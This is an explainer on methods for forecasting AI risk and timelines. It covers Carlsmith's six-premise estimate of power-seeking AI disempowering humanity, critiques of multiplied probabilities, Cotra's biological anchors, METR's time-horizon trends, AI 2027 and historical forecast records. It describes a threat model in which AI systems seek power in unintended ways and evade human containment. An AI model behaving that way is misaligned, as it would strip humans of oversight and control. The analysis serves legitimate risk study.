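Carlsmith (2021) applied decomposition to a narrower claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He considered whether, by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower humanity, and whether this will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to represent what gaining power would achieve.

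The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
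| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
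| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. He expects it to be very hard to make a capable system completely safe if training selects for good behaviour and developers can't directly inspect or control its aims. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. On the fifth premise, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. But by that point people would already have failed to respond to earlier warnings, so he doesn't put the probability below 40%.

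In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. His original estimate of 5% was also unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think figures like these are too unreliable to inform policy. Carlsmith published his mainly because readers would have learned even less about what he believed from the phrase "significant risk".

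The estimates for each premise are more informative than the total. The superforecasters' total was 0.2% and Carlsmith's was 5%, but they were more worried than he was about the first three premises, and the product of their estimates for those three was twice his. They were less worried about what happens after dangerous systems exist. The largest disagreement was over the chance that people would fail to contain those systems, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. He lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to theirs.

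The 0.2% figure is the product of the superforecasters' median answers to each premise. The group's direct estimate for all six together was 1%. A product of medians doesn't generally equal the median of the products, so some difference is unsurprising. But one would also expect a direct estimate five times the product if the forecasters had not fully assumed the earlier premises were true when judging the later ones.

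### Why the product can be too low

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, recounted in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), is the election forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of becoming the Republican nominee. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, which alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast. Yudkowsky objected to the method, because a candidate who has passed five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

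Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of having durable support, in which case he passes each stage with probability 90%. Otherwise his support is a fad, and he passes each stage with probability 40%. His chance of passing any single stage, judged in advance, is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives a 1.6% chance of passing them all. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, which is seven times as high. If he passes the first five stages, we should be 94% sure that his support is durable and give him an 87% chance of passing the sixth.

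Carlsmith's premises may have similar common causes. Someone who learned that the first four were true would also learn that companies take large risks and governments respond slowly, and both facts bear on the fifth. The superforecasters' 5% might reflect confidence that humanity would rally after a trillion-dollar disaster, but they might equally have imagined the disaster happening in a world otherwise like today's.

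The product can also be too low because people avoid numbers close to 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-step claim more than 11%, even if every step is almost certain. Carlsmith tested himself by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

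Finally, multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives only the probability that the outcome happens by one particular route. If that route has a 5% chance, and there is a 3% chance of the same outcome by some other route when the first fails, the total is 5% + 0.95 × 3%, or nearly 8%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases such as somebody building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Nielsen's chain also leaves out other routes. One of his readers noted that machines no cleverer than people could transform the world if they could be copied and run as quickly as software.

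In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), AI safety researcher Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, since all six conditions have to hold for catastrophe, while Soares's is disjunctive, since any one of several conditions is enough. In Soares's view, survival requires a long run of successes. Yet his own figure, more than 77%, is also a product. He gave 85% to the systems arriving in time, 95% to alignment being hard if they do, and 95% to catastrophe if both are true. A product is low only when some of its inputs are low, and neither model shows that its inputs are right.

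### How a good story hides its steps

A forecaster who refuses to split up a claim can make the opposite mistake. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. This can't be right, because every added detail is another way for the story to be false.

A scenario might consist of five events: a company automates its research, the resulting system develops aims that nobody intended, testers miss those aims, the company releases the system, and the system seizes control of the power grid. If each event has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 33%. A reader who finds each step convincing may feel that the probability is closer to 80%. Setting the scenario in California, if that also has an 80% chance, makes it easier to picture but lowers its probability to 26%.

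In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith granted that multiple-stage fallacies were a worry, but he defended splitting a claim into stages because leaving it whole can obscure how many things must be true for it to hold. He had that same concern about his own conclusion, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong.

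Disjunctive arguments can inflate a probability too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* considers someone who lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 2%, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A forecaster who puts each at 5% and adds them gets 50%. People rarely write out this sum. More often they just say that "the case for X is disjunctive", which makes the overestimate harder to spot.

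The practical remedy is to estimate the same probability in more than one way. Good Judgment's survey did this by asking superforecasters whether the product of their conditional probabilities differed from the number they would have given directly, and in which direction. A large difference shows that at least one of the two numbers needs more thought, but not which one is wrong.

### Bates's model and the choice of average

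So far each premise has had a single number. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argued that this leaves out an important fact, that people are very unsure what the numbers should be. Bates wrote the essay in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated a probability of about 15% for catastrophe if AGI is built.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that AGI had been invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Bates then borrowed a technique that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. For each question, a computer picks one person's answer at random, then it multiplies the chosen answers together. After 5,000 rounds, about half of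 the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the products was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

The spread is lopsided because the probabilities are multiplied. Four answers of 60% give a product of 13%. A fifth answer of 10% would lower it to 1.3%, but a fifth answer of 100% would leave it at 13%, so a high answer can't offset a low one. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low and that the AI risk community has been systematically overestimating it.

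The first conclusion doesn't establish the second. When premises are independent, the expected value of their product equals the product of their expected values:

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y]

A catastrophe might require two premises to be true, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each averages 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%. The four possible combinations give 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which also average 25%. Three of the four are below 10%, so we probably live in a low-risk world, but the overall probability of catastrophe is still 25%.

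Bates converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. In the example this gives 13%, about half the expected risk.

Bates's data fit the equation. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was 9.65%, and multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers gives 9.74%, with missing answers probably accounting for the difference. So sampling over uncertain premises did not change the expected risk. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from using geometric means of odds, both for the individual questions and for the final products. A geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than an ordinary average when most values are above 50%, as the survey answers were, but it is lower for the final products because most of them were small.

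Commenters on the essay objected that 1.6% could not be a fair betting probability. One imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, so someone using it would expect to lose $11 and turn down a good bet. Another commenter noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the average risk, which is more than the 1.6% given for all the worlds together.

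Bates replied that the products could be seen as forecasts by different people, and the geometric mean of odds is a common default for combining those. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10, the ordinary average is about 5% and the first forecast barely affects it, whereas the geometric mean is about 1%. Ord and others had argued against using the geometric mean even for this purpose. A commenter proposed combining people's answers to each question with geometric means, then taking an ordinary average over the remaining uncertainty when deciding how to act. That seems right if the 5,000 products represent worlds we might be living in, as Bates describes them, because a person deciding whether to bet doesn't know which of those worlds she is in and should weight each by its probability.

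Bates cared more about the spread than about any average, and compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If a builder reveals that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%, the buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do. This advice helps when the buyer can find that out. But the survey can't distinguish people who answer 50% because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss from people who can't decide between 1% and 99%. It measured how much 42 people disagreed, which may be a poor guide to how the risk varies between possible worlds.

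The model also assumes that the premises are independent, and Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when they are not. If the probabilities in the two-premise example are always both high or both low, their product is either 81% or 1%, and the expected risk rises from 25% to 41%. Picking the answer to each question from a random respondent removes any such correlation, because it usually multiplies a worried respondent's high answer to one question by other people's answers to the rest.

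Multiplying each person's own six answers preserves those links. Bates did this at a commenter's request and found a geometric mean of 2.3%. The survey had also asked the same people for the overall probability directly, and the geometric mean of those answers was 23%. A few tiny products may explain part of this tenfold gap, since trimming the outlying answers in the main model raised its geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. The rest would have to come from respondents, who seem to have given overall probabilities higher than their own six answers implied.

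## How are measured trends turned into a date?

Carlsmith and the people Bates surveyed put numbers on things that nobody can measure. Other forecasters start with a quantity that people do measure, such as the amount of computation that goes into training AI systems. They estimate how much of it a transformative system would need and work out when the trend will get there. If the quantity is now h, has to reach H, and doubles every d months, the wait in months is

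d × log₂(H ÷ h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. The hard part is estimating H and d and deciding whether the doubling will continue. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known attempt to estimate H.

### How much computation does a mind take?

GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 10^23 calculations. Cotra had no transformative AI to examine, so she estimated, in several ways, how much computation it took to produce a human mind, the only kind of general intelligence that exists.

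The lowest anchor is the number of calculations a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, it performs 10^24 in 10^9 seconds, or roughly thirty years. That is only ten times as many as GPT-3's training used. The highest anchor is the number of calculations performed over the course of evolution. Cotra estimated that the brains of all the animals that led up to us performed more than 10^40. She counted only nematode worms, because there have been so many of them that other animals barely change the total.

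The anchors Cotra took most seriously lie in between. For these, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need with current methods. The estimate depends on how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If that takes an hour instead of a second, each training example requires 3,600 times as much computation. She tried lengths from seconds to years. In a related version, she based the number of adjustable values in the network on the size of the human genome.

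The other half of the model covers how much computation developers can afford. Cotra projected how much they would spend on the largest training run, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how fast better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result. These effects multiply, so if spending doubles in a year, prices halve and algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient, "effective" computation grows sixfold.

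Each anchor spans several powers of ten, so for any given year there is some chance that its requirement is already within reach. Cotra averaged those chances, giving more weight to the anchors she found more plausible. Suppose three anchors had weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, and their chances of being within reach by 2040 were 90%, 50% and 10%. The overall chance would be 18% + 25% + 3%, or 46%. Doing this for every year gives a distribution of dates, and the median of Cotra's was in the early 2050s.

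### Do the anchors carry any information?

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that these quantities are no guide to AI, because engineers don't have to build a mind the way nature did. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

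David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific version of the objection in a reader's comment that later appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To get from a brain to a machine, Cotra had to judge how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than nature's. She chose a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at the slow pace Cotra assumed, algorithms improve nearly 200-fold in twenty years, almost as much as the whole adjustment.

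Scott Alexander defends the anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the dates barely change if you keep only the most plausible one, a brain-like network that has to plan over hours or days. This shows that the odder anchors did little to distort the forecast, but the remaining one still relies on the analogy that Yudkowsky rejects.

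His point about scale seems stronger to me than it may look, because the gap between GPT-3 and AGI was about twelve powers of ten.

A thousandfold error in the requirement is three of those twelve orders of magnitude. It shifts the date by about five years if effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra roughly assumed, and by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold, so the choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster.

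Developers have since trained models with far more than 10^24 calculations without producing a transformative system, so the childhood anchor was too low. The higher anchors remain untested. Alexander thinks no new method has yet overturned the trends that Cotra relied on. The nearest candidate is the models that appeared in 2024 and use extra computation to reason before they answer, which some people count as the sort of change Yudkowsky expected.

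### Finding the error

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, and by 2026 most of the forecasts Alexander surveyed fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's model had put the chance of arrival by the middle of that range below 10%.

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's 2023 model with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Davidson had extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, but the two models shared most of their assumptions. Spending and hardware prices had moved much as both forecasters expected. Neither had allowed for developers running each training job for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, a tripling.

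Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classification programs, by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. But later research found that progress at the frontier was much faster than progress on matching AlexNet, an easy task with few improvements left to find. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, twice the figure Crox used.

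A simplified version of the model shows how much each error mattered. Suppose effective computation has to grow by twelve powers of ten from 2020, at a constant rate:

| Assumptions | Computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Combined | Years needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly as Cotra and Davidson had them | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Correct computation only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
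| Correct algorithms only | 2.8× | 3× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Correct both | 3.6× | 3× | 11× | 12 |
| Correct both, using Ho and colleagues | 3.6× | 6× | 22× | 9 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms brings the date forward by nine years, and correcting only the figure for computation brings it forward by four. The first row gives 2042 instead of the early 2050s partly because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

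Cotra's report made this diagnosis possible by stating each input separately and telling readers that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist soon cited that admission as a reason for distrust. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also noticed that the model treated this rate as a single fixed value, which made its range of dates too narrow. If Cotra had published only "about 2050", critics could have corrected nothing but the date. Still, the correction came after the data, and nobody can score the new forecast of 2030 yet.

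### METR's time horizon

Unlike Cotra, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, directly measures what they can do by comparing them with people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

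The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on each one. They then fitted a curve for each model, giving its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was five times shorter, as was typical, o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and about 12% of 18-hour ones.

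A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

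Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and horizons had since doubled about every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). They extended this trend to a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The trend then sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached about 27 hours. From 27 hours to 167 is a factor of 6.2, or 2.6 doublings, so the date for a one-month task depends on the doubling time as follows:

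| Doubling time | Months from November 2026 | One-month tasks at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 8 | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| 4.8 months | 13 | December 2027 |
| 6.8 months (207 days) | 18 | May 2028 |
| 12 months | 32 | July 2029 |

In early 2025, with o3 at 110 minutes, the same target was 6.5 doublings away. Each extra month in the doubling time then delayed the projected date by 6.5 months, compared with less than three now. Forecasts are more sensitive to the doubling time when the target is further away, and forecasters also have less data for estimating it then.

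### Measuring long tasks

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better measured than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowance for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error in those times as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, although at the current pace that would move the projected date of a one-month horizon by only about four months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a separate set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, within the range of recent estimates. But it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

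*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's figure for that model was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough for the model to fail at them. METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and in May it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but adding long tasks requires a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

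Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed this easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so part of the acceleration around then may come from the choice of tasks. This can't explain the fast growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on what one measures.

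The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR agrees that its tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but were improving on them at a similar rate. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so someone who knows the code might need only a few hours for a "27-hour" task.

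Figures from inside the companies are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon about a tenth as long as METR's. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or a one-year delay at the current pace, if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark.

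*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes that condition. Its adjusted version of OpenAI's data puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates, and growing much more slowly. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the task length at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Dependable performance seems to be improving more slowly than occasional success, and it matters more for estimating when AI could replace workers.

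Tasks that need judgement may be even further behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

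### Exponentials and S-curves

Few things grow exponentially for ever. Many follow an S-curve, which starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. If E is the value that the exponential would have reached and K is the ceiling, the simplest S-curve, called the logistic, has the value

E ÷ (1 + E ÷ K)

The S-curve is only 1% lower than the exponential when E is 1% of the ceiling, and only 9% lower when E is 10% of the ceiling. Nearly all the information about the ceiling is in the later part of the curve, where the forecaster has no data.

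Suppose time horizons follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 150 hours, rather than an exponential. When the measured horizon is 27 hours, it would be 18% below the exponential trend, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 4.4. Neither change would be easy to detect, because the interval around a single model's horizon can run from 5 hours to 66. Yet AI would never reach the one-month task, which is longer than the 150-hour ceiling. With a ceiling of 200 hours, AI would reach it after 18 months, compared with nine and a half on the exponential trend.

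METR reports that a logistic curve fits its data poorly because growth shows no sign of slowing, and that small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it is weak evidence that none exists, since the data would look much the same with or without a ceiling until AI got close to it.

Knowing what drives the trend might settle the question. Spending on computation can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, for instance, and training on automatically checked answers may stop helping on tasks where nobody can check the answers. But a new method can start a fresh S-curve as an old one flattens, so that the combined curve keeps rising. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns generalises this pattern to technology as a whole. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that new methods will keep arriving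 in time, and the fit can't show whether they will.

### AI 2027

The trend might also become faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relied partly on that possibility in *AI 2027*, a scenario it released in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its supporting forecast gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. One argument for such a curve is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require many new skills, whereas someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year project.

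On this curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 5 months, the ones after it take 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and the infinite series sums to 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon just over four years from now, whatever the horizon is today.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this a central complaint in a long 2025 critique. If a forecast gives almost the same date whether it starts from a horizon of an hour or a fraction of a second, it depends very little on METR's measurements. titotal also objected that the curve fitted the past badly. Extended backwards from a 5-month doubling time in 2025, the curve puts about ten years between GPT-2's two-second horizon and o3's 110-minute horizon, but the actual gap was six years. The forecasters could reply that the speed-up began only recently, but then they would be inferring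 the shape of the curve from very few models.

In August 2025, commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread by tdo, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the superexponential line in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year. One called this strong evidence against the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the first half of 2026, only months behind the line. The scenario's dates were more accurate than its mathematics justified, but the critique of the curve still stands, since a trend can speed up without heading for infinity.

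*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%.

By then the group had a new model, and its dates also moved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered H, the 80% horizon that such a system would need, from three years to one. The change to H is a judgement prompted by how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed, and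 it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new doubling time.

No measurement shows what H should be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They began relying more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, which have a more natural end point.

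The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put a 50% chance on such AI arriving before 2029.

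The model had given this result less than a 4% chance, which is a reason to trust the model less. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm answer. One of its methods kept the old model and used only the runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That date comes from a small, extreme set of runs from a model that had just predicted badly. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

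The new evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* treats superintelligence in 2027 as a realistic possibility but puts the probability of fully automated AI research that year at under 50%, on the grounds that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates.

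## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that machines will replace AI researchers in 2027, let alone Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. But people have made long-range technology forecasts for more than a century, and the dates in many of them have passed. The record is hard to interpret because most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, and the forecasts people still quote tend to be the embarrassing ones.

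### Forecasts whose dates have passed

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest extrapolations towards what people now call the Singularity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling at a regular rate, and inferred a general "Law of Acceleration". By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought, whose progress he expected to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

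Adams got his dates by dividing history into phases and supposing that each one lasted the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next phase would last about 17 years and the one after that about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half, and the limit would come in 2025. The rule also gives different answers in different units, which a real law of history couldn't do. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a calculation in months would make the next phase last five years instead of 17.

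*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes testing patterns like this one by asking whether they would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. The paper applies this test to Robin Hanson's model, which dates the next economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones. The industrial revolution might have come much later if Europe had lacked large coal deposits, so the dates look too accidental to form a law. Adams's law, which he drew from coal, fails for the same reason. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does much better, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while technological civilisation lasted.

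The best-known failures come from the first decades of AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But Luke Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it. For example, many accounts describe the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as an attempt to create AI in one summer. In their proposal, the organisers wrote only that a summer's work could bring a significant advance on one or more of several problems. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted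 him.

The record contains fewer wild predictions than people think, and most of them come from a small group of people in one period. This supports Karnofsky's view that past hype is a weaker reason for doubt than people suppose, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were accurate.

In the 1993 essay that supplied Nielsen's three steps, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. Because Vinge gave no probability, it will be hard to judge how accurate he was. "Surprised" might mean that he saw a 5% chance of arrival outside that range, or a 30% chance. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2032, readers could fairly call the forecast either a miss or an error of two years in nearly forty.

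Sceptics have extrapolated badly too. Theodore Modis, a physicist and critic of the Singularity idea who forecasts with S-curves, predicted that internet use would level off near 72%. Internet use has since passed that level, widely in the United States and narrowly worldwide. His data came from too early in the curve to show where it would level off.

### Counting hits and misses

These cases show that people have erred in both directions, but not how often, since they aren't a random sample. Several researchers have tried to do better by collecting many forecasts and judging them all the same way.

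In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala searched a collection of 257 predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Most of the dates were still in the future, so they could not score the predictions and looked for patterns instead. The dates were scattered over many decades and did not converge over time. More than a third fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and colleagues repeat these results, along with the widely cited finding that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'.

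That last finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, for example by building a model or relying on expert authority, and they agreed with the correction. The dates are still so widely scattered that most of them must be wrong, but the study is no evidence that expertise is useless. The collection also probably leans towards early dates, because someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to publish than someone who has no idea when it will arrive.

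The 2014 paper also examined five famous predictions in depth. It concludes that in 1956 a sensible observer should have trusted the Dartmouth organisers, who were leading researchers with a concrete plan, far more than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the following decade. Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth. If that conclusion is right, the usual signs of a reliable forecaster were misleading in this case, although five cases chosen for their fame can't show how often that happens.

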